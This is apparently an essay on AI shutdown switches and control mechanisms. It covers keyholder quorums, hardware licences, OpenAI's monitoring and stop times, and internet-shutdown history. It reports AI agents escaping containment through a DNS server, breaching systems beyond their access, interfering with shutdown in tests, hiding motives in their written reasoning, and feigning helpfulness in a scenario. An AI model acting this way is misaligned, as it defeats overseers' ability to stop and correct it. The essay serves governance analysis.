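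That condition is hard to meet. Suppose there is a probability c that a single event captures or coerces every holder, such as a threat from a president who can dismiss them all or an attack through a flaw in the signing device they all use. The chance of a wrongful stop is then c + (1 − c) × 0.12 per cent. If c is 1 per cent, the chance is 1.1 per cent, almost ten times the rate for independent holders. If c is 5 per cent, the quorum protects against misuse no better than a single holder.

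Adding more holders barely helps. A 5-of-9 rule would reduce independent wrongful stops to 0.003 per cent, but with c at 1 per cent the total would fall only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent. The same event could also prevent the holders from acting in a real emergency, so c limits the reduction in missed stops too.

A law that made three cabinet members the keyholders would offer little protection against their president. A judge, an independent regulator and an executive at the developer would be harder to coerce as a group, because they have different employers and different reasons to refuse. They would still share a weakness if one company made all their signing devices.

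### How many should have to agree

The best k depends on how much harm each error does. We can compare quorums by their expected loss per year:

Expected loss = (rate of real emergencies × chance of a missed stop × harm) + (rate of attempted misuse × chance of a wrongful stop × harm)

Suppose a real emergency occurs once every ten years and somebody tries to misuse the switch once a year. The next table shows the expected annual loss for three pairs of harms, assuming the holders are independent.

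| Holders who must agree | Missed stop $100bn, wrongful stop $10bn | Missed stop $1tn, wrongful stop $10bn | Missed stop $100bn, wrongful stop $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single holder | $1.5bn | $10.5bn | $51bn |
| 1 of 5 | $2.3bn | $2.3bn | $226bn |
| 2 of 5 | $231m | $272m | $22.6bn |
| 3 of 5 | $97m | $868m | $1.2bn |
| 4 of 5 | $815m | $8.1bn | $845m |
| 5 of 5 | $4.1bn | $41bn | $4.1bn |

Someone who mainly fears an AI catastrophe should prefer two signatures (middle column), while someone who thinks a wrongful stop could help a president seize power should prefer four (last column). To compare the two risks, we can multiply each harm by the yearly rate of the events that could lead to it. Three signatures remain best until the result for emergencies is about 2.6 times the result for misuse, or the result for misuse is about 65 times the result for emergencies.

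A shared weakness matters more than small differences in k. In the first column, a c of 1 per cent adds about $200 million a year, twice the loss from all independent errors in a 3-of-5 quorum. It adds about the same amount for any k, so changing the number of signatures required can't fix it.

Signatures also take time to gather. Suppose each holder takes 30 minutes on average to reply, with replies arriving at random and independently. If an operator calls all five at once, the first reply takes 6 minutes on average (30 ÷ 5), the second another 7.5 (30 ÷ 4) and the third another 10 (30 ÷ 3). A 3-of-5 quorum therefore takes 23.5 minutes on average, less than the 30 minutes for a single holder, because the operator doesn't have to wait for any particular person. Waiting for all five takes over an hour on average.

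This delay belongs in the first half of the formula, because damage continues while the operator waits. If an emergency in the first column does $200 million of damage a minute, waiting ten more minutes for a third signature costs $2 billion per emergency, or $200 million a year. That is more than the $134 million a year the third signature saves, so two signatures are the better choice.

No quorum of people can act fast enough to stop a disaster that takes seconds. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* argues that defenders in nuclear or cyber war may need to be given some authority in advance, because there may be no time to ask for it. A similar arrangement for AI could let any one of the five holders stop a system for an hour but require three to extend the stop. Wrongful stops would be more common, since one holder could cause them, but each would end after an hour unless two more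 holders agreed to extend it. Even an hour may be too long for a hospital without a backup.

### Permission to stop and permission to run

A quorum of holders can be required either to stop a system or to keep it running. If k of n holders must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block the action by refusing. Their refusal leaves the system running in the first case and stops it in the second.

| Rule | Who can force a stop | Who can prevent a stop | If every holder falls silent |
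|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 must sign to stop | Any three | Any three | The system keeps running |
| 3 of 5 must sign to keep running | Any three | Any three | The system stops |
| 3 of 3 must sign to keep running | Any one | Only all three together | The system stops |
| 1 of 5 must sign to keep running | Only all five together | Any one | The system stops |

Both 3-of-5 rules require the same number of holders to force a stop, but if an attacker cuts the holders' communications, the AI keeps running under the first rule and shuts down under the second. The DNS root works like the second rule because its signatures expire unless they are renewed. Only three of its seven officers need to attend, so it can tolerate four absences.

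Engineers have a practical reason to prefer permission to run when the chips' owner may not cooperate. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and can block a stop signal. They conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off switch. For a developer willing to stop its own servers, a stop quorum is simpler and much less likely to interrupt service by accident.

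### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a quorum for AI chips in his essay *d/acc* (2025). He generally wants technology that strengthens defence without giving more power to a central authority. He would start with legal liability and turn to the chip quorum only if he were convinced that liability was too weak. He would then want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for more dangerous AI.

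Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that needed a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so there would be no practical way to authorise one machine without authorising all the others.

The all-or-nothing signature is a good safeguard against a president who stops everyone else's AI but exempts the army's, because nobody can choose whom to spare. Buterin thinks legal shutdown orders are likely to end up with such exemptions. The signature would bind an army only if the army's chips contained the mechanism, so the scheme also needs inspections.

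But the same feature makes the switch useless against a single rogue agent, because using it would also stop the hospital's prescription checks and nearly everything else. Holders who know this may hesitate even in a serious emergency. Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could halt the world's AI data centres by refusing, or demand concessions in return for its signature.

The data centres could also stop by accident, about once every three years if each body missed one weekly deadline every ten years. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to less than once in a thousand years if the misses were independent, but then no single body could force a pause.

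Buterin admits that the plan has holes and could only be temporary, since he expects that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. A pause at the lower end of his range also might not stop a determined state. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI estimates, a 90 per cent cut would leave 2 million, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though a single group would still have to bring those chips together.

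### FlexHEG and shared rules

Petrie and colleagues describe a more detailed plan, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out of the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The rules would expire, perhaps every three months, and the chip would then stop until its owner installed an update with valid signatures.

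Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest different quorums for different decisions. New rules would need the signature of every "approver", probably a major state or group of states, so none of them could use the chips against another. If the approvers couldn't agree, a majority could extend the old rules, so no single state could gain leverage by threatening to let them lapse. With only three approvers, however, two could collude against the third.

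The extension rule has a loophole that would let a few approvers publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. If an extension needed only one signature, a state could do this alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, checking remotely which rules a chip is running, or keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, though this last idea still needs research.

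FlexHEG chips could also require an operating licence, and Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough. This arrangement, shown in the last row of the table above, is almost the opposite of Buterin's plan. A hospital in Brazil would be safe from a shutdown as long as one of the states was friendly, but so would a dangerous developer that one of them protected. With five such states and the error rates used earlier, 41 per cent of necessary stops would fail.

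To protect ordinary users, the chips could fall back on a permanent "baseline ruleset" when their licence or rules expired. Small clusters could then run anything, and larger ones could run approved models. This would greatly reduce the harm of a wrongful stop, since a hospital could keep an approved model running while the big training runs halted. But the baseline would be very difficult to build, and nobody could reliably correct mistakes in it later. A model might also prove dangerous after its approval had become irrevocable.

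Another international plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), treats FlexHEG as a possible foundation but would pursue simpler mechanisms at the same time. One is offline licensing, which uses only an expiring chip licence. The other is the "fixed set", which limits which other chips a chip can join to form a large cluster. Both could reduce risk sooner, and FlexHEG could incorporate them later.

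### Would the chips obey?

FlexHEG has to withstand the intelligence services of powerful states, and Petrie and colleagues expect the necessary physical security could take years to develop. A state could also corrupt the chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie would thoroughly test about one finished device in a thousand. If a factory included 1,000 compromised devices, there would be a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one. A smaller batch would probably escape sampling, and stealing a powerful model may require only one compromised device.

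They have a good reply, which is to combine several defences. Inspectors could watch the factories, customers could receive devices at random, and intelligence agencies could look for secret data centres. Two rival blocs could also each supply a processor for every device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. Using two processors would make it harder for one flaw to affect every chip, and so reduce c, but a failure in either processor could stop the chip.

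Even in a perfect enclosure, a chip would still lack the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say models lack, so it couldn't distinguish someone searching a program for security flaws to repair from someone searching for flaws to exploit. Like other chip licences, FlexHEG also doesn't cover small collections of older or unregistered chips. It is therefore better suited to large training runs than to stopping an agent mid-attack.

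### Would rival states share the keys?

Each added veto makes abuse harder but slows agreement. Aarne and Petrie observe that if all approvers must accept a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks in effect decides how strict the rules are. Requiring only a supermajority would avoid this, but a supermajority could also approve rules that throttle a type of chip used mainly by one country, so major states would probably insist on a veto anyway. Giving one state several representatives, each with a vote, wouldn't add independent judgement, because the state would have reason to make them vote together.

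A state might also join and then cheat. Aarne and Petrie fear that one could secretly find a way around the rules on its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw, while everyone else remained bound. They model the decision to defect and find that an agreement could hold if each side sees at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, values victory about one and a half times as much as the present balance of power, and has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning if it defects first. Those figures leave little margin, because if we count both defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much as staying.

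Responding to the fear of abuse, the designers argue that governments will build this system only if they come to think AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that in that case they will impose controls anyway. Shared control would then be better than control by one state. This argument is persuasive if governments have already decided to act, but less reassuring for chips that manufacturers install in advance, because whoever later gains control of the signing keys could use them. Petrie and colleagues concede that there is little guarantee that those who set the rules would limit their own future powers.

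Partly for these reasons, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. The chips would let states prove to one another what they had and hadn't trained, but nobody could use them to stop another country's computers. If one state broke the agreement, the others could respond at once, because no locked ruleset would restrict them. Each government would still need a way to stop the systems on its own territory, and would have to decide for itself who held the keys.

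## Would a central switch stop the system in time?

However many people hold the keys, a shutdown switch helps only if it stops a dangerous system before the system does most of its harm. Supporters of a central switch think it often would, while people who prefer edge control, or no switch at all, have more doubts. The speed of the switch itself settles little, because a stop has five stages:

1. Detection: a person or a monitoring program notices something wrong.
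2. Verification: somebody checks that the alarm is real.
3. Decision: somebody with the authority orders a stop.
4. Execution: the machines carry out the order.
5. Confirmation: somebody checks that the system, and anything it set in motion, has stopped.

The total delay is the sum of all five, and a faster switch shortens only the fourth.

### OpenAI's times for each stage

OpenAI has published times for several of these stages since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which search the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat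 safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system finding something of concern.

If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is a sensible default when nobody can explain the alarm.

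OpenAI reportedly gave Congress a similar account. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, describes a 2 September letter to 31 members in which it named "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as its end goal. He points out that the 30 minutes are for checking an alert, and that OpenAI did not say how long it would take in total to stop an agent after the first alert.

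Control Room, the halt system OpenAI built for its research models, carries out the stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary record of recent permissions. OpenAI wants to make it immediate.

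| Stage | OpenAI's stated time | The stop of 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alert within 30 minutes after monitoring finds a concern (a target) | Alert within 15 minutes |
| Verification | Up to 30 minutes | A person acknowledged the alert 3 minutes later |
| Decision | No separate time | No separate time |
| Execution | Up to 35 seconds (Control Room, announced in November) | Automatic shutdown failed; a person stopped the run about 2.5 hours later |
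| Confirmation | No time given | No time given |

If every stage takes as long as OpenAI allows, the model stops producing output about an hour after the monitoring system first finds a concern. The switch accounts for 35 seconds, or about 1 per cent, of that hour. If losses ran at $10 million a minute, as Knight Capital's did in 2012, the hour would cost about $600 million and the switch's share would be about $6 million. Making Control Room instantaneous would therefore save much less time than halving the time for verification.

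The 35-second figure for Control Room also applies only to research. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system with its own arrangements for taking a model down. An order to halt a model that a hospital uses would go through those arrangements, and we can't tell from the Control Room figure how long they take.

### What happened on 20 September

A real stop that month took much longer than the targets. OpenAI was testing an agent on a search task without internet access. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent could still reach a DNS server and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since tightening its controls in August.

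According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring worked but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. Stopping it took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes in total, but would have taken about 18 minutes if the shutdown had worked when the person acknowledged the alert.

The escape did little damage, as far as anyone has reported, but it is the best available evidence of whether a central switch works under real conditions, and it counts against relying on the design alone. OpenAI had detection, a person on duty and an automatic stop, and the automatic stop still failed. Control Room should make that kind of failure less likely, because a job must keep getting permission to continue. OpenAI also says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. It would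 be more reassuring to know how often the company has tested it on a misbehaving job.

OpenAI then stopped far more than the one run, pausing training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company had said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running more simulated attacks on the system. It also decided to plan a new run instead of continuing to train the model that had escaped. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the company's announcement on 23 October that training and internal use had resumed.

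### Dangers that nobody notices

All these times start when monitoring detects a problem. OpenAI took nine days to detect the July breach, over 200 times as long as the hour its later targets allow for everything after detection. Before then, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a capability level it calls Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

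Wider coverage doesn't help if the monitors are inaccurate. They rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in this text. The detectors that read internal activity provide a second source of useful evidence if the written reasoning is misleading.

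*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes an extreme version of this problem. In one of its two endings, an AI with its own aims behaves helpfully until people have let it run much of the economy and the armed forces. Nobody sees a reason to stop it while a stop would still work, so even a fast switch offers no protection in that ending.

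Supporters can answer that few dangerous systems would be so patient or so consistent, and that the agents of 2026 left plenty of evidence. That is a good reason to have a switch for the clumsier systems that come first, but a weaker one for much more capable systems. For those, Amodei's proposal to test models before release and block dangerous training seems more relevant than an emergency stop. In some laboratory tests, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the mechanism that enforces a stop needs to be out of the model's reach.

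### Letting a machine decide

The quickest way to make a shutdown faster is to automate it, as OpenAI says it eventually wants to do for severe cases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that work at OpenAI already stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. In that case, verifying the alarm and deciding to stop take almost no time.

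An internet connection is a good trigger for automatic shutdown because no model in training is supposed to have one, and equipment can detect it. An agent's intentions are much harder to check, which leads to more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 jobs a day and one of them is dangerous. If the monitoring flags one in a thousand harmless jobs, it produces about 100 false alarms a day for one dangerous job.

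A company may be able to tolerate false alarms in research. Control Room can stop one job and leave the rest running, so 100 false alarms would interrupt 100 jobs, and engineers could restart most of them the same day. If each false alarm shut down a public model for every customer, the hospital could never rely on it. Automatic stops for public services therefore have to act on one account or agent at a time, with people deciding on anything broader. The exception might be an attack too fast and widespread to stop by blocking accounts one by one.

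### What a legal order would add

An official who orders a stop has to go through the same stages, and usually starts later because monitoring alerts go to the developer. Before the official can act, somebody has to report and explain the incident, lawyers have to decide whether it meets the legal test, and the official may have to consult colleagues. The developer must then check that the order is genuine before its engineers carry it out.

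Officials have so far been slow to get even basic information. Goryachev reports that members of Congress sent OpenAI more than 23 questions about the Hugging Face breach on 10 August, with answers due by 24 August. The answers took 23 days, and Representative Greg Casar, who helped lead the inquiry, complained that the company had not provided what they asked for. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September.

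Suppose a legal order takes six hours, which would be quick for a government. If the company waits for the order, stopping the system takes seven hours instead of one. If the company stops the system first, the order adds no delay and serves to keep the system off until somebody has fixed the problem. The law could therefore require developers to stop dangerous systems immediately and let officials decide when the systems may restart.

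Officials would have time for that second decision. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. After the July breach, the company reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and on 18 August a significant number had still not resumed. OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. An outside authority could check that judgement without slowing the emergency stop.

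If a developer refuses to stop, even a slow order is better than none, but officials might have to send it to a cloud provider or data-centre operator, and would want to prepare for that. Sobel's proposed British amendment would give operators as much notice as possible and let them challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Notice and a hearing help to prevent wrongful stops, but they delay the shutdown if they come before it.

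### Britain's reason for refusing a switch

In September 2026 the British government's Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a switch because the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Taken literally, this is correct. British people and companies use models that run in other countries, and a minister in London can't shut down a data centre in Virginia or find every open-weight model that people in Britain have downloaded.

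Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, had already argued for a more limited power. Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on a threat within its own borders, he said, according to Computer Weekly. Like Sobel, he was thinking of cyber-attacks and superintelligence projects run from British data centres, where an order could at least stop work in a known building.

The two sides are mostly talking about different things. The Cabinet Office's reason refutes any claim that Britain could protect itself from AI in general with a central switch. But a power to shut down particular British sites could still be useful, just as it is useful to be able to close a dangerous factory at home even though there are others abroad. This narrower power would do less than its popular name suggests, because it wouldn't stop an attack on British hospitals from machines abroad. Britain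 would then have to rely on the other country's government, the developer, and the hospitals' own defences.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A switch that shuts down closed models can contain a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too, and open-weight models are now only months behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap, of six to seven months, in the skill that matters most for attacks on computer networks.

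Suppose a closed model that can break into well-defended networks comes out in January. By these estimates, a model with similar skills would become available for anyone to download sometime between April and August. After that, a central switch could still stop the closed model, but it couldn't keep the ability away from people who want to misuse it. If the developer kept its model private for two months before release, the switch could block access to the ability for two months longer, or about five to nine months in all.

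The switch still has some use after nine months, because by then developers will have newer closed models with new abilities. At any time, it covers roughly the latest few months of progress. The value of this delay depends on using it to strengthen defences, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out about restrictions on access.

The lag also limits how long a halt can usefully last. If governments stopped work on closed models for a year while open-weight developers continued at their present pace, the open models would catch up after about three months. It might take longer, since open-weight developers may learn from the closed models they are trying to match. An American order also couldn't prevent a Chinese company from releasing its next model. A long halt therefore needs something like the international agreement that MIRI's researchers want, though an emergency stop of one closed model could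 be done without it.

Raschka's figure comes from benchmark scores, which may not show how well a model carries out a long attack. A downloaded model is less dangerous when it runs on a few dozen chips than when it runs as thousands of agents in a large data centre. The number of chips may matter as much as the model, and a cloud provider can still cut off access to the chips.

### After a model has escaped

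If a model copies its own weights to computers outside the developer's control, the developer's switch can no longer stop it, so the stop has to finish before the copy does. If the weights fill one terabyte and the agent can send data out at one gigabit a second, copying them takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. A stop within OpenAI's one-hour targets would interrupt the copy, but one as slow as the stop on 20 September would come too late, though nothing suggests that the agent in September tried to copy itself. At ten gigabits a second the copy takes 13 minutes, and both stops would be too slow. The time available therefore depends on the connection, and limiting outgoing traffic to a tenth of a gigabit a second would stretch the copying to 22 hours. That would give people much more time than any likely improvement to the switch.

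Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a worldwide shutdown was almost impossible. His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three options governments would have after an escape, and concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Covering much of the world would take many weapons, and some shielded computers would probably survive. The pulses would also wreck power grids and hospital equipment, and a nuclear-armed state might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

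Another option is to shut down the global internet. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so no single operator can turn it off. Governments could interfere with DNS, cut cables, or order their networks to stop exchanging traffic. But the rogue AI would keep running inside any data centre that still had power, and its copies might still be able to communicate through a few networks that stayed connected. Meanwhile, payments, deliveries and emergency services would fail, and the people fighting the AI would lose much of their ability to coordinate.

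The last option is to release other AI systems to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computers. This might do less damage to everyone else, but these systems would have to be very capable and able to spread through other people's machines, so nobody might be able to stop them either.

None of these can replace stopping a model before it gets out. Their weakness strengthens the case for giving developers a fast way to stop a model, and for firmly limiting what a model can reach during training.

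### Measuring a stop

A central switch can stop jobs on a developer's own machines, cut off the accounts of a closed model's customers, and shut down data centers whose operators obey. It can't recall copied weights, stop programs that an agent has left running elsewhere or, without help, shut down machines in another country. In several cases between these, nobody can judge from design documents whether the switch would work, but drills could measure it.

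The most useful evidence would be a timed test of the whole shutdown process. A company could plant a harmless agent that breaks a rule, without warning the staff on duty, and record how long each stage takes. The clock should run until somebody has confirmed the shutdown by checking the agent's outside accounts and any programs it started. Goryachev recommends that every company running agents use a real test to tell its executives how many minutes pass between an alert and a stopped agent. A company that uses another developer's model can test only its own part, because it can revoke the agent's access but has to rely on the developer to stop the model.

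One successful test is weak evidence that the switch is reliable. If 59 independent tests in a row finish within an hour, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of such stops would. A developer could run that many tests on research jobs in a few months, but ControlAI's twice-yearly drills would take almost 30 years. The drills would be more useful for finding hospitals that have no backup than for showing that the switch is reliable.

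Governments could test the process for ordering a shutdown without interrupting service. An official could send a practice order late on a Saturday night and time how long the developer took to find the right engineer and confirm that the order was genuine. It is harder to test whether work restarts elsewhere after a data centre closes, because operators would have to shut down a real site, with its tenants' agreement, and track where the traffic went.

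## What governments have done with the power to shut down the internet

A practice order can show how quickly officials could stop an AI system, but not whether they would use the power only in emergencies. No government has held a general AI shutdown power long enough to have a record of using it, but many have held a similar power over the internet. An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access or major online services, usually on a government's orders. Officials often justify it as a response to an emergency. These shutdowns are critics' main evidence that governments would abuse a central AI switch.

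### How many shutdowns there are

The best-known count of internet shutdowns comes from Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners in the KeepItOn coalition. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total so far, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Access Now originally counted 75 shutdowns in 2016, the first year it covered. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* reports that 28 countries had shutdowns that year.

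Myanmar had 95 shutdowns in 2025 and India had 65, together just over half of the total. Pakistan had 20 and Russia 19. Armed conflict led to 125 shutdowns, protests and political instability to 64, elections to 12 and school exams to 11. A few are counted in two categories because disputed elections often lead to protests.

The total depends heavily on what counts as one shutdown. Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* requires that a disruption last more than an hour and that staff can attribute it to someone who caused it deliberately. Staff check traffic measurements against news reports, official orders and local accounts. Each decision normally counts as one entry, so a ministry that plans cuts for a whole exam season gets one entry, while a ministry that makes ten separate decisions during a month of protests gets ten. A ban on a messaging app that lasts for years gets one entry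 a year.

The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, while Access Now lists 11. Much of the gap comes from Iraq, where Access Now groups 36 nationwide exam cuts and 16 more in the Kurdistan region into six entries.

Both counts miss a lot. Access Now thinks Myanmar's army has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody documented. China has few entries because its permanent censorship reduces the government's need for shutdowns. India has many partly because its courts made officials publish their orders, so better oversight can make a country look worse. Better documentation also accounts for some of the rise since 2016. Even recent totals keep changing. TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* gave the figures as 296 for 2024 and 283 for 2023 when they first came out.

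Not all of the 313 entries represent somebody switching off the internet. They include 94 blocks on particular platforms, as well as disruptions caused by missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid and by hackers' attacks. Access Now opposes every shutdown, so it doesn't sort them into justified and unjustified ones. The figure measures how often people cut others off, and we would need to know the circumstances to judge how often they abused a power.

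### What officials say and what is happening at the time

The authorities publicly admitted to only a third of the shutdowns during protests in 2025, leaving aside India, where the law requires them to publish their orders. Rosson and Anthonio found that when the authorities did admit to a shutdown, they cited national security or public safety, though most of the shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. Papua New Guinea's police minister blocked Facebook for two days in March, when the prime minister was due in court in a corruption case. The police minister cited misinformation and pornography as the reasons.

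Officials or network operators sometimes blame an outage on a technical fault. Cameroon lost much of its internet service for most of a day in October 2025, while officials were counting votes in a disputed election. The operators blamed a problem at the point where an undersea cable comes ashore. Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering because service came back so quickly, while the Internet Society treats the cause as disputed. An AI company that stopped its model under a secret order could also blame a fault, and its customers would find that claim just as hard to check.

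The worst shutdowns hide violence. Rosson and Anthonio list 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses. In Tanzania, the government cut off internet access across the whole country for five days around the October election while security forces shot protesters.

Exam shutdowns are a different sort of misuse, because the officials probably do want to stop cheating. But they cut off hospitals, shops and everyone else to do it, and a student with a hidden earpiece can still make an ordinary phone call. The Internet Society counted 17 of these shutdowns in 2019 and 85 in 2024. The power can spread this way without any secret motive, because officials who can easily cut the internet start doing it to deal with ordinary problems.

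Most shutdowns are short. About 71 per cent of those in the Internet Society's data lasted a day or less, and 95 per cent ended within 30 days, which fits the claim that a shutdown is easy to reverse. But the platform blocks still in force have a median length of more than 900 days, so a temporary measure can become permanent.

### Egypt, January 2011

Internet shutdowns first drew international scrutiny after Egypt and Libya restricted access, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat*. Egyptians began mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak on 25 January 2011, and organisers called for a larger demonstration after Friday prayers on the 28th. Shortly after midnight that Friday, the country's internet providers began to disconnect from the global network.

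They did this through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach, and did not cut any cables. These announcements are called routes. If a provider withdraws its routes, computers elsewhere can no longer find a path to it. Renesys, an American company that monitored routing, saw Telecom Egypt, the state operator, start withdrawing its routes at 12.12 a.m. Raya followed a minute later, Link Egypt at 12.17, Etisalat Misr at 12.19 and Internet Egypt at 12.25. About 3,500 routes disappeared in all. The gaps between the withdrawals suggested to Renesys that officials were telephoning the companies one by one.

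The Egyptian government also told mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone said at the time that Egyptian law obliged it to obey. One internet provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Mobile calls came back on 29 January and the internet on 2 February, about five and a half days after it went down.

Mubarak resigned on 11 February despite the shutdown. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that it helped Mubarak's opponents, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves, and the protests spread from Tahrir Square to many other parts of Cairo. That is plausible, but the organisers had already expected 28 January to be the biggest day, and one case isn't enough to tell whether the shutdown made the protests larger.

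Egypt's shutdown shows that a government needs no special device to cut off the internet if a few companies will obey it. Several of the providers were private, yet the five networks all began to withdraw from the internet within 13 minutes of one another. A Cairo court later fined Mubarak and two former ministers for the shutdown, but a higher court overturned the fine in 2018.

### India's rules and the Kashmir judgment

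India is the most useful test of whether law can contain a shutdown power, because it is a democracy with written rules and an independent supreme court. Until 2017, local magistrates often cut the internet under an old law against unlawful gatherings. The national government then issued rules under the Telegraph Act of 1885 that let the national home secretary, or any state's, suspend service in a "public emergency" or for public safety. The rules defined neither term. In urgent cases a lower official could act, but the home secretary had to confirm the order within 24 hours.

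A committee of three senior officials had to review each order within five working days. All three worked for the government that had issued the order, so their agreement was weak evidence that the order was justified.

On 5 August 2019 the national government revoked the special status of Jammu and Kashmir, India's only state with a Muslim majority. Hours earlier it had cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet there. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, asked the Supreme Court to intervene because her journalists couldn't work. The court gave its judgment in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on 10 January 2020, after five months of shutdown. It held that:

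- the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet
- the government must publish suspension orders, so that people can challenge them
- an order must be proportionate to its purpose and can't last indefinitely
- the review committee must look at a continuing suspension every seven working days

But the court told the government to review its own orders instead of restoring the connection. Later that month, officials allowed slow mobile internet, at first only for about 300 approved websites. High-speed mobile service returned on 5 February 2021. The Internet Society counts the whole period as one shutdown of more than 550 days, the longest in any democracy, although Kashmiris had some access for the last year of it.

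Officials have complied unevenly since. In late 2020 the government limited each order to 15 days, but officials could issue another. A parliamentary committee reported in 2021 that neither of the responsible ministries kept records of shutdowns. Human Rights Watch and India's Internet Freedom Foundation counted 127 shutdowns from 2020 to 2022, 37 of them to prevent cheating in exams. Of the 18 states that shut down the internet in those years, 11 had not published their orders as the court required. New rules in 2024 kept the 15-day limit and explicitly required officials to publish their orders.

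Shutdowns in India fell from more than 100 a year between 2019 and 2021 to 65 in 2025, the fewest since 2017, according to Access Now. The judgment may have helped by giving lawyers a standard to cite and making shutdowns visible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the steepest fall came years after it. Officials have also found other tools. In December 2025 they banned unauthorised VPNs, which hide users' online activity, in part of Kashmir for two months. Police reportedly penalised about 800 people.

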